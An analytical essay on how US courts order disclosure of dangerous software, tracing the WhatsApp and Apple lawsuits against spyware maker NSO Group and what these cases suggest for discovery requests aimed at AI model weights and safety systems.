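# Court-ordered disclosure of dangerous software: WhatsApp v. NSO, Apple v. NSO and access to AI model internals

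## How US courts order disclosure, and what a model's internals are

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit, before trial, in which each side must give the other relevant information it holds. The lawyers run most of it without a judge, and it can reach material that a company has never shown to an outsider. This is usually emails and contracts, but occasionally it is software that could do harm if it leaked, or the safeguards that control such software. One party then tells the judge that it cannot prove its case without seeing inside the system, and the owner answers that showing the system to anybody is dangerous.

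In 2024, disclosure became an issue in two lawsuits against NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments. In *WhatsApp Inc., et al. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited, et al.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered NSO to give the messaging service WhatsApp information showing the full functionality of NSO's spyware, including the program called Pegasus. Apple, which had sued NSO separately, withdrew its suit that year because continuing might have exposed how Apple detects spyware. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, now face similar disclosure requests. A judge deciding whether to order disclosure of such a model's weights or safety systems will look to cases like these, but will start with the ordinary rules of discovery, which do not mention AI.

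### From the request to the sanction

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern civil suits in the federal trial courts. Rules 26 to 37 cover discovery, and the University of Iowa reprints them in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*.

A party begins with a written request under Rule 34. It may ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, electronic information or physical things that the other side controls, and it must describe what it wants "with reasonable particularity". The word "test" matters for software because a party can ask to run a system under supervision, which is a much smaller demand than asking for a copy. The other side normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific grounds, state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection, and allow inspection of the rest.

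If the two sides cannot settle the objection, the requesting party can ask the judge to order production by filing a motion to compel under Rule 37. Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI filed such a motion in January 2026 to obtain OpenAI's source code. They told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al.* (2026), that they could not answer the central questions of their antitrust suit without the code.

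Rule 26(b)(1) sets the test for such a motion. The material has to be relevant to a claim or defense in the case, and the discovery has to be proportional, meaning worth its burden. On proportionality the judge considers:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in controversy
- the access each party already has to the information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
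- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

Rule 26(b)(2)(C) also requires the judge to limit discovery that duplicates other evidence or that the party could get from a more convenient, less burdensome or cheaper source.

Danger to people outside the lawsuit is not on the list. An owner who fears a leak must either argue that the risk is a form of burden or ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c), which can limit who sees disclosed material and how they use it. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the burden of showing good cause for such an order always stays on the party seeking it. Among other things, the judge can forbid the discovery outright, confine it to certain subjects, substitute a different method, or name the people who may be present.

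For software, approved people commonly review the secret material on a controlled computer, with limits on copying. A judge can also read the material privately (in camera review) or have a neutral expert who answers to the court examine what the opposing party may not see.

An owner who still refuses after an order faces sanctions under Rule 37(b). The court may treat a disputed fact as proved against the owner (an evidentiary sanction), bar it from offering certain evidence, or hold it in contempt. The court may also impose a terminating sanction, which dismisses a disobedient plaintiff's case or enters default judgment against a disobedient defendant. The disobedient party normally pays the legal costs its refusal caused the other side, unless it had a substantial justification for refusing.

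### Trade secrets and the burden of proof

Companies often resist discovery on the ground that the material is a trade secret, but that alone will not defeat a request. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), a case about the Federal Reserve's confidential policy directives, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that there is "no absolute privilege for trade secrets". It noted that trial judges rarely forbid all disclosure of them and more often restrict it to the lawyers or to the parties.

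For ordinary material, the party opposing a request must show that it is irrelevant or otherwise objectionable, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Trade secrets get more protection. Under *In re Remington Arms*, a 1991 appellate decision about a gun maker's documents, the owner must first show that the material is secret and needs protecting. The burden then shifts to the requesting party to show relevance and need. If it does, the judge weighs that need against the injury disclosure would cause.

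A request for source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built, can fail if the party requesting it doesn't need it. The leading example is the Federal Circuit's *Drone Technologies, Inc. v. Parrot S.A.* (2016). Drone Technologies sued Parrot, a maker of small consumer drones, for patent infringement, and the trial judge ordered Parrot to produce all its source code without giving reasons. Parrot turned over more than 14 million pages, along with the code that let users pilot the aircraft. It withheld the code that ran on board but offered to let Drone Technologies inspect it. Parrot also offered to concede every element of the patent claims to which the on-board code might matter, provided Drone Technologies could prove the elements concerning the remote controller. The judge entered a default judgment against Parrot.

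The Federal Circuit threw out both the order and the judgment. Drone Technologies had never explained why it needed anything beyond the piloting code. In a footnote, the court added that the trial judge should have weighed the needs of the case against the consequences of a leak, because even rigorous efforts to obey a protective order may not prevent an accidental leak. The court also said there that the duty to produce has "no source-code exception".

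An owner who thinks a discovery order is wrong usually cannot appeal it straight away. Parrot asked the appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order correcting a lower court in the middle of a case. The court refused because Parrot could appeal from the default judgment, which meant Parrot had to lose in the lower court first. Its repeated offer of inspection helped it on appeal. A court may presume that a party who hides evidence does so because the evidence is bad for it, but the Federal Circuit found that the record did not support that presumption here.

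Micron Technology, an American memory-chip maker, made an argument closer to the one an AI developer would make, and lost. Yangtze Memory Technologies, which Micron described as a Chinese state-owned company on a restricted US export list, had sued it for patent infringement in California. Micron's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2025) includes orders setting out the terms the companies had agreed on. Outside lawyers and experts could read source code on a secure computer in a room without internet access, but Yangtze's own employees could not see it. The lawyers could request up to 1,500 printed pages, with no more than 30 consecutive pages, and had to keep the printouts locked up and log everyone who inspected the code.

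Yangtze's lawyers asked for 73 printed pages on how Micron makes its chips. Micron offered 15, citing an earlier theft of its technology by a Taiwanese company and, later, national security. The magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles many discovery disputes, ordered all 73 pages, and the district judge agreed. The Federal Circuit declined to step in, calling the fear that outside counsel would break the protective order "conjecture". Micron then asked the Supreme Court whether a judge may order such production without considering the government's national-security interests. Fed Circuit Blog's *In re Micron Technology Inc.* (2025) reproduces the question. The Court denied the petition on June 30, 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Won't Stop Chinese Firm From Reviewing Micron's Code* (2025).

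The case shows that a general fear of leaks does little to prevent disclosure once a strict protective order is in place and nobody can point to a breach. Its facts limit how far it applies, though. Micron had itself agreed to a limit about twenty times higher than the request. "Source code" was also a loose description of the pages, which came from a document that included title and summary slides. They were valuable to a rival, but they were not a working system that a thief could run.

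Courts can order plaintiffs to disclose their own secrets in the same way. In the Federal Circuit's *Buergofol GmbH v. Omega Liner Company, Inc.* (2025), a maker of plastic films had sued a former customer for patent infringement and then resisted handing over the films' specifications. The trial judge reviewed the withheld documents privately, accepted that publication could hurt the company, and ordered it to give them only to the customer's outside attorney. The judge reasoned that the company had put the films at issue by suing over products that used them. The appeals court let the order stand. Apple was in a comparable position when it sued NSO, though its secrets were detection methods.

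### What "internals" can mean for an AI developer

These appellate rulings concerned code and manufacturing documents. An AI developer holds several other kinds of material that an opponent might call the system's internals, and each has a different use in a lawsuit.

| Material | What it is | Why a litigant might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable instructions from which the developer builds its programs, including those that train and run the model | To show how a product works, or that it uses a patented method |
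| Model weights | The numbers learned in training which, with a small amount of code, are enough to run the model | To run independent tests, for instance of whether the model reproduces a protected text |
| Training data | The text, images and other material from which the model learned | To show that the developer copied the plaintiff's work |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that the developer gives the model before a user writes anything | To show how the developer told the model to behave |
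| Conversation logs | Stored exchanges between users and the model | To show what the model told an injured person, or how often it gives a certain kind of answer |
| Misuse filters | Programs that detect and block harmful requests or answers | To show that a safeguard was missing or too weak |
| Monitoring rules | The criteria by which the developer flags accounts or conversations for review | To show that the developer noticed a danger, or should have |
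| Safety test reports | Results of the developer's tests for dangerous or faulty behavior | To show what the developer knew when it released the model |

The developer's safety-critical internals are its non-public safeguards and the records about them: misuse filters, monitoring rules, test reports and reports of past incidents. Some of this is also threat intelligence, meaning what a defender knows about attackers and how to detect them. Apple wanted to keep this kind of information out of court.

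The damage from a leak would depend on what leaked. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Someone who obtained the filters could study how to get past them, while leaked logs would expose users who have no part in the lawsuit. The usefulness of the material varies just as much. A plaintiff who wants to prove that a company knew about a risk needs the test report and the emails around it, and will probably learn nothing about that from the weights. A judge can't weigh the need or the danger when a party simply demands "the model", so the duty to describe a request with particularity matters a good deal here, as does the duty to look for a less burdensome source.

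### Which rulings bind a later judge

Precedent is a past ruling that a later court must follow or may draw on. Supreme Court decisions on federal law bind every federal court, and a precedential opinion of a regional appeals court binds the district (trial) courts under it. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, or the same judge in a different case. The order against NSO and the ruling on OpenAI's source code both come from district courts, so they can only persuade a later judge, either by their reasoning or because the facts are similar.

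Even the appellate rulings have limited reach. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole country, but in *Drone Technologies* it applied the law of the regional appeals court for Pennsylvania to the discovery order and the sanction, and its own patent law to the question of relevance. It also applied the discovery rules from before the December 2015 amendments. The decision would not bind a California judge hearing an injury claim against a chatbot maker. The court labeled its Micron and Buergofol orders nonprecedential. In both, it asked only whether the trial judge had clearly abused his or her discretion, so it might well have also let stand an order refusing Yangtze the 73 pages. When the Supreme Court declines to hear a challenge to a ruling, it does not endorse that ruling.

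Apple's withdrawal has no legal authority, because the court did not rule on Apple's reasons for dropping the suit or decide whether a protective order could have kept its detection methods safe. A later judge can still treat the withdrawal as evidence of how one company with long experience of spyware judged the risk.

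## WhatsApp v. NSO: the order to produce Pegasus code and the price of refusal

WhatsApp and its parent company Facebook, now called Meta, sued NSO in California in October 2019. They alleged that NSO had sent malware through WhatsApp to about 1,400 phones and other devices so that its customers could spy on the people using them. They brought hacking claims under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent, and a contract claim that NSO had broken WhatsApp's terms of service. The court dismissed a fourth claim, for trespass, early in the case.

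The attack exploited the way WhatsApp connects people. A signaling server sets up the connection between two users, and a relay server then carries their data. NSO built a modified copy of the WhatsApp app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. NSO's customers used it to send specially made files through WhatsApp's servers, and the files put Pegasus on the target's phone. *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out these facts, which NSO mostly did not dispute. WhatsApp could not see from outside how the Installation Server chose which WhatsApp servers to use, a detail that later became important.

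NSO first argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for, which delayed the dispute over evidence for years. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that argument in November 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2023 (Lubin, 2025, *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*). The two sides then spent most of 2023 and 2024 arguing about what NSO had to disclose.

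### Foreign law as an excuse

NSO asked for a protective order excusing it from discovery, arguing that US and Israeli restrictions impeded disclosure. It also asked to move the whole case to Israel. Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused both requests in November 2023. According to Bloomberg News' *WhatsApp Malware Suit Against Israeli Spyware Firm to Stay in US* (2023), she did not accept that American limits on data transfers would hamper NSO's defense in California.

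In the Ninth Circuit, a foreign law that forbids disclosure does not automatically excuse a party from a US discovery order. Judges apply a five-part test from *Richmark Corp. v. Timber Falling Consultants*, a 1992 appellate decision. The Richmark factors are:

1. how important the information is to the case
2. how specific the request is
3. whether the information originated in the United States
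4. whether the requesting party could get it some other way
5. whether refusal would undermine important US interests, or disclosure would undermine important interests of the country where the information is

After considering the whole test, Hamilton simplified it for later disputes. She would look at the first two factors, and NSO would have to comply if a request was "sufficiently important and specific". Otherwise, foreign law might still excuse NSO from complying. *Order re Motions to Compel and Motion for Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes this ruling and then applies it.

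The simplification mattered because only the fifth factor directly concerns another country's security. After November 2023, NSO could no longer expect Hamilton to weigh Israel's interests again each time WhatsApp requested something. It could only argue that the particular item was unimportant or that the request was too vague. Neither argument was promising for the core of the spyware, because the lawsuit was about that spyware.

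### Four categories in February 2024

WhatsApp moved to compel production, and on February 23, 2024 Hamilton ruled on four categories of information.

The first issue was which spyware NSO had to disclose. The judge adopted WhatsApp's definition of "all relevant spyware", which covered any NSO spyware that targeted WhatsApp's servers or used WhatsApp to reach a device. NSO had given no good reason to limit the definition to Pegasus or to one operating system. WhatsApp's complaint had referred to "Pegasus or another remote access trojan" and to phones running Android, iOS and Blackberry software. Disclosure covered the period from April 29, 2018 to May 10, 2020, a year on either side of the alleged attack. WhatsApp could ask for more if it found evidence that the attacks had gone on longer.

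WhatsApp later complained that NSO's own account of events had helped set those dates. In 2020 NSO's lawyers had told the court that the complaint concerned about 40 days in spring 2019, adding, "And since May 13, 2019? Nothing." According to WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025), discovery showed that NSO had attacked WhatsApp before that period and continued after WhatsApp sued. NSO had also stopped its witnesses from answering questions about anything outside the two-year window. This is WhatsApp's account, but when only one party knows what its software did, that party's description can influence how much of the software the judge orders it to disclose.

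The second category was how much of the spyware's operation NSO had to reveal. NSO offered information on the "installation layer", the part that gets the program onto a phone. Hamilton rejected this offer because WhatsApp had alleged that the software also took data from the phones. An offense under the federal hacking statute requires that the defendant access a computer and "thereby" obtain information, and the installation layer would not have shown how the spyware extracted data. She ordered NSO to produce "information sufficient to show the full functionality of all relevant spyware".

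NSO won on the third category, the names of its customers. It had argued that its customers, not NSO, operated Pegasus, so WhatsApp was entitled to learn what those customers had done. But Hamilton did not think their identities were needed to determine NSO's own role. She also noted NSO's offer to concede that government customers had used Pegasus to obtain information from phones.

The fourth category was the architecture of NSO's servers. Hamilton asked WhatsApp's lawyers what they expected to learn from it, and they said it would help them understand more fully how the spyware worked. She concluded that they would already learn that from the full-functionality information and refused the request "at this time".

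The order was careful and only a partial win for WhatsApp. Hamilton considered what each category of information would prove, and she excluded two kinds that NSO and Israel had strong reasons to hide. She also in effect returned to the fourth Richmark factor, whether another source exists, by treating the server architecture as less important once the same facts were available elsewhere.

### When the order came to mean code

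The February ruling required NSO to produce "all relevant spyware" and "information sufficient to show the full functionality", but it never mentioned source code. News reports typically presented it as an order to hand over source code, as in The Record's *Spyware maker NSO Group ordered to turn over Pegasus code*, and the first requirement gave them some basis for this. NSO took advantage of the wording of the second, which a company could read as a demand for design documents, manuals and testimony.

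In July 2024 WhatsApp moved to compel production of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) server that had held Pegasus source code. NSO answered that Hamilton's February order never used the word "granted" about the code. It said it was preparing to ask her to reconsider the order or clarify whether it required source code.

She granted WhatsApp's motion and wrote that "full functionality" had been "intended to require NSO to produce Pegasus computer code". NSO also had to produce code for any other relevant spyware, and code it had moved off the AWS server since November 2020. She added that she had already weighed the Richmark factors and was not doing so again. She considered the code important and specific enough that NSO had to produce it despite the foreign restrictions.

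This order, docket number 358, almost certainly dates from August 1, 2024. The docket on PacerMonitor shows a hearing on the server motion scheduled for that day, and Law360 lists an "Aug. 1 order" among the case documents. NSO was therefore not explicitly ordered to produce code until August, more than five months after the ruling that the press had reported as a code order.

Hamilton was less favorable to WhatsApp on witnesses. According to The Record's report *Judge says maker of Pegasus spyware does not need to provide sought-after*, she decided that the three NSO executives who had already agreed to testify were enough, although WhatsApp said NSO had hand-picked them and others knew more.

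Hamilton also denied several of NSO's requests for WhatsApp's information. In February she refused to make WhatsApp hand over messages it had exchanged after the suit began with Citizen Lab, a research group that had helped it identify victims. NSO said the messages were relevant to the allegation that its customers had misused Pegasus against civil society, but Hamilton could not connect that allegation to any element of the remaining claims or defenses.

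In August, NSO again sought documents, this time showing where WhatsApp's servers were, which access limits NSO had supposedly got around, and what WhatsApp had told law enforcement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Discovery Letter Briefs, Motions to Seal* (2024), dated August 27, denied these requests because WhatsApp had to prove the facts in question, so only WhatsApp would suffer if it had produced too little. The ruling gave a plaintiff some room to withhold details of its own security defenses, as long as it could prove its case without them.

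### Code that only Israelis could read

NSO produced only the Pegasus code from the AWS server, which it made available for viewing in Israel, by Israeli citizens only.

At a hearing on November 7, 2024, NSO's lawyer Aaron Craig argued that Israeli law prevented NSO from sending the code abroad and that producing the code in Israel complied with the order. Hamilton said she had expected a physical copy in her courtroom and that NSO had understood this. "I think anything else is pure gamesmanship," she said, according to Courthouse News' *Judge weighs sanctions against Israeli spyware company NSO Technologies*. Craig replied that he had never seen a court end a case over an implicit part of an order.

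NSO also suggested that WhatsApp could either hire Israeli lawyers to read the code or apply to the Israeli government for an export license to use it in the United States. WhatsApp's lawyers cited three earlier decisions in which federal courts in California had found that producing source code abroad, or somewhere distant and hard to reach, did not satisfy the discovery rules.

In her December 2024 ruling, Hamilton called NSO's arrangement "simply impracticable" for a lawsuit in California. She also found that, given the history of the case, NSO could not reasonably claim that it only ever had to produce what was on the AWS server. The code was her main concern, but WhatsApp also complained that NSO had refused to produce internal communications about WhatsApp's vulnerabilities, messages about its dealings with a US company called Westbridge, and key financial records.

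NSO's arrangement partly resembled guarded inspection, the usual review of secret code on a controlled computer. But guarded inspection lets the other side's lawyers and experts use at trial what they learn from the code. Under NSO's terms, WhatsApp's American trial lawyers, the judge and a jury could not look at the code. Hamilton faulted this lack of access. She did not rule that NSO had to give up physical control of every copy, or that inspection in a secure room in California would have been inadequate.

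WhatsApp never received usable code, as far as the public record shows. In December 2024 Hamilton found that NSO had not produced the code in a form "meaningfully accessible to plaintiffs or to the court". Her ruling settled liability and ended the remaining discovery disputes, so WhatsApp had less reason to keep asking for it. At a hearing in August 2025, WhatsApp's lawyers still complained that NSO would not tell them how it collected WhatsApp messages.

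### Israel's seizure of NSO's files

Years before Hamilton ordered any disclosure, the Israeli government took its own steps to keep NSO's secrets out of the case. In July 2020, about nine months after WhatsApp sued, a Tel Aviv judge approved a government request to seize documents at NSO's offices. The government then obtained a gag order that stopped the Israeli press from reporting the seizure. *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets amid WhatsApp vs NSO* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024), written for the journalism group Forbidden Stories, revealed it four years later.

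According to their report, Israel feared that discovery would cause "grave damage to the State of Israel's national security and foreign relations". In 2020, NSO's lawyers also worried that the files within reach of discovery could include NSO's full customer list, with US customers on it, and material on the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Only the US government can assert the state secrets privilege in US courts, but Israel had another way to block the evidence through its power over a company in Israel.

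The story relied on emails and files that hackers had taken from Israel's justice ministry. Amnesty International's Security Lab could not verify the emails cryptographically and found signs that the hackers worked in the Iranian time zone, but it saw no obvious tampering in the PDF and Word files the reporters cited. The reporters also had background sources and another official document. The ministry denied acting to obstruct the lawsuit. Apple cited the reports when it withdrew its own suit that September.

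It is unclear how far the seizure prevented NSO from complying. NSO could display the AWS server's code in Israel, so it still had at least some of Pegasus. Hamilton's December ruling does not mention the seizure. She treated the obstacle as Israeli legal restrictions, which she had already weighed in 2023, and held NSO responsible for the evidence it failed to produce.

### Whether NSO argued that disclosure was dangerous

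NSO's public arguments were about law, relevance and its own interests. It said that US and Israeli restrictions were an obstacle to disclosure, and that the installation layer was enough for WhatsApp, which did not need the full code. Hamilton's orders of February, August 27 and December 2024 do not mention any argument that a leak of Pegasus would let criminals or hostile governments break into people's phones, though NSO may have made that argument in the many sealed filings.

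It had an obvious chance to raise the point in August 2024. The two sides had agreed on a protective order that let either object to showing its confidential material to the other's experts. The objecting party had to prove that "the risk of harm that the disclosure would entail" outweighed the other side's need, given the proposed safeguards. WhatsApp already had five technical experts from one firm and wanted to add seven from another.

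NSO objected that the extra experts were unnecessary. It suggested that WhatsApp might be trying to harm NSO and its defense by spreading its secrets widely, hiring so many experts that none would be left for NSO, or shopping for a better opinion. Hamilton found no evidence of a bad motive and thought two teams were reasonable in such a technical case. She approved six of the seven experts and told the parties to discuss the seventh, for whom WhatsApp had listed no previous clients.

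Israel's claim of "grave damage" came closer to arguing that disclosure would be dangerous, but it concerned Israel's own security and diplomacy, and the government made it to an Israeli court. Hamilton never had to decide whether WhatsApp's need for the code justified a risk to people outside the case, or what kind of room, computer or vetting would make Pegasus safe to inspect. Although Pegasus is among the most dangerous software, these orders are therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a well-supported claim that a leak would harm the public.

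### The sanction and what depended on it

In October 2024, WhatsApp asked the court for a terminating sanction, which would have decided the case in its favor, or, failing that, for evidentiary sanctions. NSO called the request for a terminating sanction "ludicrous".

Hamilton thought a terminating sanction might be justified because NSO had withheld evidence on the key facts, but she preferred to use milder penalties when they were available. She decided to impose evidentiary sanctions as needed and to reconsider a terminating sanction only if WhatsApp could not prove its claims without one. WhatsApp had proposed evidentiary sanctions on four topics. She ultimately imposed one, treating it as established that NSO had deliberately chosen to use WhatsApp's servers in California.

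That fact mattered because a California court can hear a claim against an Israeli company only if the company has a sufficient connection with the state. WhatsApp had to show that NSO expressly aimed its conduct at California. NSO replied that WhatsApp had no signaling servers in California and only some of its relay servers there, and that WhatsApp's own system picked the server for each message. WhatsApp could not check this without the code for the Installation Server.

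| Ruling | Evidence apart from the sanction | What the sanction added |
|---|---|---|
| The court has jurisdiction over NSO | Pegasus code passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019 | NSO chose those servers on purpose |
| NSO broke the federal hacking statute | NSO obtained details of target phones through WhatsApp's servers | Nothing |
| NSO broke the California hacking statute | The same conduct, using relay servers in California | Intent to target California, if the statute requires it |
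| NSO breached the terms of service | NSO reverse-engineered the app, and users must accept the terms to open an account | No formal sanction, though NSO's withholding of evidence counted against it |

On the federal claim, NSO argued that its messages had passed through WhatsApp's servers like anyone else's, and that whatever Pegasus collected came from phones, which WhatsApp did not own. Hamilton found that NSO had exceeded its authorized access when it "fingerprinted" the phones, which it had to do before Pegasus could install itself. The Installation Server exchanged messages with each phone through WhatsApp's servers and got back details of the phone's operating system and memory that an ordinary user could not have obtained. Hamilton did not decide whether taking data from users' phones would also be enough for WhatsApp to win.

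NSO appeared to accept these facts but disputed their legal meaning. Hamilton found that NSO had acted intentionally, because it redesigned Pegasus after WhatsApp closed the first security hole. The fact that customers operated the software was not a defense, since the statute also covers conspiracy.

WhatsApp therefore won its main claim without the code. It had testimony from NSO's executives and documents in which NSO advertised what Pegasus could do. This casts some doubt on the February order, in which Hamilton said that WhatsApp needed information about the spyware's full functionality to understand how it extracted data. NSO had offered a partial substitute at the time by proposing to concede that its customers used Pegasus to obtain information from phones.

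The order was still defensible when the judge made it. The executives had not yet testified, and the offered concession covered only what customers took from phones. It would not have established what passed through WhatsApp's servers, the fact that decided the claim. But the outcome suggests that a judge worried about dangerous code could take testimony and concessions first, then ask which disputed facts only the code can settle. In this case, the only such fact might have been how the Installation Server picked a server.

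### How much the ruling is worth to later courts

Lubin argues that the judgment has limited value as precedent because Hamilton used sanctions to avoid the difficult legal questions. His main example is jurisdiction. US courts had dismissed earlier spyware suits against NSO because the victims and events were mostly foreign, and future plaintiffs would like to know whether sending an attack through a California server changes that. Hamilton used a sanction to make up for missing evidence, so her ruling does little to help a plaintiff who faces a more cooperative defendant.

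He is mostly right about that. Before she turned to the sanctions, Hamilton had said that the 43 transmissions supported jurisdiction, so the sanction was not the only basis for her conclusion. But the transmissions do not show who chose the route, which is what NSO contested. NSO's lawyers seem to have thought the sanction decisive. They accused WhatsApp of seeking a sanction that it needed "to avoid dismissal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Spyware Maker NSO Group Counters Meta's Bid For Court Sanctions* (2024).

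His second example, the contract claim, is weaker because Hamilton did not impose an evidentiary sanction there. She reasoned that nobody can open a WhatsApp account without accepting the terms, and that NSO had no plausible explanation of how it got the app without doing so. NSO had also refused to identify the phones used to create its accounts. Another court could draw the same inference even if it had no discovery order to enforce.

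Lubin accepts that the federal hacking ruling did not depend on sanctions. He objects that the ruling is narrow because it leaves open whether a technology company can sue over the hacking of its users' phones. That is true, but courts often decide cases on the narrowest ground available, and the court would have had the same reason to do so if NSO had obeyed every order.

The law on where people can sue spyware makers has also developed independently of this judgment. Bloomberg Law's *El Salvador-Based Reporters Revive Spying Suit Against NSO Group* (2025) reported that a divided Ninth Circuit panel revived a suit against NSO by 18 journalists based in El Salvador in July 2025. The trial judge had dismissed the suit because the events took place almost entirely abroad.

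None of this affects the discovery orders, which are most useful to a judge facing a request for dangerous software. Hamilton reached them by ordinary reasoning about importance and specificity, before imposing any sanction. They do not bind a later judge, but NSO's bad conduct is a stronger reason for caution in relying on them. NSO disputed whether an order without the word "granted" was an order, then produced a fraction of the code in a place where WhatsApp could not use it. A developer that objected early, with evidence, and offered a workable form of inspection could fairly say that its case was different.

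### The verdict, the injunction and the appeal

Liability was already settled, so the trial in spring 2025 decided only damages. The jury awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had requested in compensation. It also found that NSO had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $167,254,000 in punitive damages.

Hamilton cut the punitive award to $4,002,471 in October. *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the jury's figure was more than 376 times the compensation. Under Ninth Circuit guidance, a ratio above nine to one requires "particularly egregious" conduct. Hamilton thought there had been too few cases about unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to put NSO's conduct in that class, so she capped the ratio at nine to one. The final judgment came to $4,447,190.

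Hamilton's sanctions ruling imposed no fine for the refusal to produce the code. NSO's whole business depends on secrecy, and if it believed that disclosure would expose Pegasus or put the company in serious trouble with the Israeli government, it could well have preferred to lose the case for $4.4 million. An evidentiary sanction protects the other party from the effects of a refusal, but it doesn't necessarily produce the evidence.

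The injunction was a bigger threat to NSO, which told the court that it could "force NSO out of business". NSO's secrecy hurt its case here too. The company said it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus, so its continuing collection of WhatsApp messages was legal. Hamilton replied that by not explaining how it collected them, NSO was improperly leaving WhatsApp to work out whether NSO was still breaking in.

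NSO also had difficulty proving that Pegasus served the public. Much of its evidence was under seal, so it relied on newspaper articles about the use of Pegasus against criminals and terrorists, but it objected when WhatsApp cited articles about journalists and dissidents. Hamilton disregarded both sets of articles. NSO's expert on law enforcement admitted that he had never seen Pegasus in use and knew nothing about NSO's clients.

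The judge granted a narrower injunction than WhatsApp had requested. It covers only WhatsApp, not Meta's other services, and does not apply to NSO's foreign government customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025), the final version, issued on November 12, bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, developing software that interacts with the service or collecting data from it without WhatsApp's consent.

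Hamilton also required NSO to delete and destroy its computer code related to WhatsApp, which she considered necessary because Pegasus is so hard to detect. WhatsApp had never been able to examine that code. It had asked that NSO be required to certify its compliance on the public docket, but Hamilton struck that provision because she had not required it in other cases. In 2026 WhatsApp returned to court and accused NSO of violating the injunction.

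NSO appealed to the Ninth Circuit in November 2025. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, writing that NSO had not made "a strong showing of likelihood of success" on liability, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) explains that NSO is challenging the rulings on liability, damages and the injunction. The institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal on May 20, 2026. A precedential decision would bind trial judges throughout the circuit. However, the appeals judges could uphold jurisdiction based on the sanction alone, without deciding whether an attack routed through a California server is aimed at California.

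## Apple v. NSO: a lawsuit withdrawn to protect detection methods

On September 13, 2024, while WhatsApp was still trying to get NSO's code, Apple asked the federal district court in San Francisco to dismiss its own 2021 lawsuit against NSO. Apple wanted to end the case before the two sides had exchanged much evidence. No court had ordered Apple to reveal how it detects spyware.

Apple needed the judge's permission to drop the case because NSO had answered the complaint in February 2024. Under Rule 41, a plaintiff can drop a case on its own only until the defendant answers or asks for summary judgment. After that, Rule 41(a)(2) requires a court order unless every party signs an agreement. Apple asked for a dismissal without prejudice, which would leave it free to sue again.

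The suit concerned an exploit called FORCEDENTRY. Attackers created Apple accounts and used them to send malicious data that installed Pegasus on a target's device without the owner noticing. Citizen Lab had discovered the exploit, and Apple had fixed the flaw before it sued. When it announced the suit, Apple (2021) said it wanted a permanent injunction banning NSO from using any Apple software, services or devices. It promised to give any damages to organizations that research surveillance and campaign against it.

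The court then paused the lawsuit while the Supreme Court considered NSO's immunity argument in the WhatsApp case, and NSO spent most of 2023 arguing that the dispute should be heard in Israel. Judge James Donato rejected that argument in January 2024. Written discovery started only after a conference in May, and four months later Apple asked to withdraw the suit.

### Apple's three reasons

Apple (2024) acknowledged in its motion that it knew in 2021 that suing would mean sharing information with outsiders, but said three developments had since changed the risk.

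Apple's threat intelligence had become more valuable. The company had built its most advanced protections so far and was using the information behind them to protect all its users. Spyware companies, including those outside the lawsuit, would try anything to get that information, so disclosing it "even under the most stringent controls" would put it at risk.

Other spyware companies had partly replaced NSO, and a judgment against NSO would not affect them. Apple added that governments had begun to act together against commercial spyware.

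Finally, Apple feared that it would give up its methods while NSO and others kept it from getting the evidence it needed. It cited press reports that Israel had seized NSO's files, but took no position on whether the reports were true. The public version of the motion omits part of this passage. Donato agreed to seal that part out of comity, or respect for foreign courts. Donato's *Order re Motions to Seal* (2024) had, for the same reason, sealed papers in January that NSO said were under similar restrictions in Israel, so the missing lines probably concern an Israeli court proceeding.

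Apple cited the growth of other spyware firms in support of two claims. It said that those firms could exploit its secrets if those secrets leaked, and that beating NSO would no longer remove much of the threat. Either claim could be true without the other. A judge deciding whether to order disclosure needs to consider the danger of a leak. The declining value of an injunction is mainly a reason for a plaintiff to drop its case, and would do little to help a defendant resist discovery.

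### How disclosure to one adversary could arm others

Just Security's *Discovery in U.S. Spyware Litigation* explains the danger in more detail than Apple did. Security teams examine crashes, logs and network protocols for signs that somebody is testing or using an exploit. An attacker who knew which signs the teams look for could design an attack that avoided them. That knowledge would be as useful to criminal groups and foreign intelligence services as to NSO, and these groups could use it immediately because their operations are already under way.

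A leak could also reduce what the public learns about spyware. Apple warns customers when it detects an attempt to infect their phones. Many then go to Citizen Lab, Amnesty International or Access Now, which can analyze the phones and learn more about the attackers' methods. The Daily Herald's *Apple seeks to drop its lawsuit against Israeli spyware pioneer NSO* credits this process with exposing major scandals in several countries. If spyware makers learned how to avoid Apple's detection, many of these investigations would not start.

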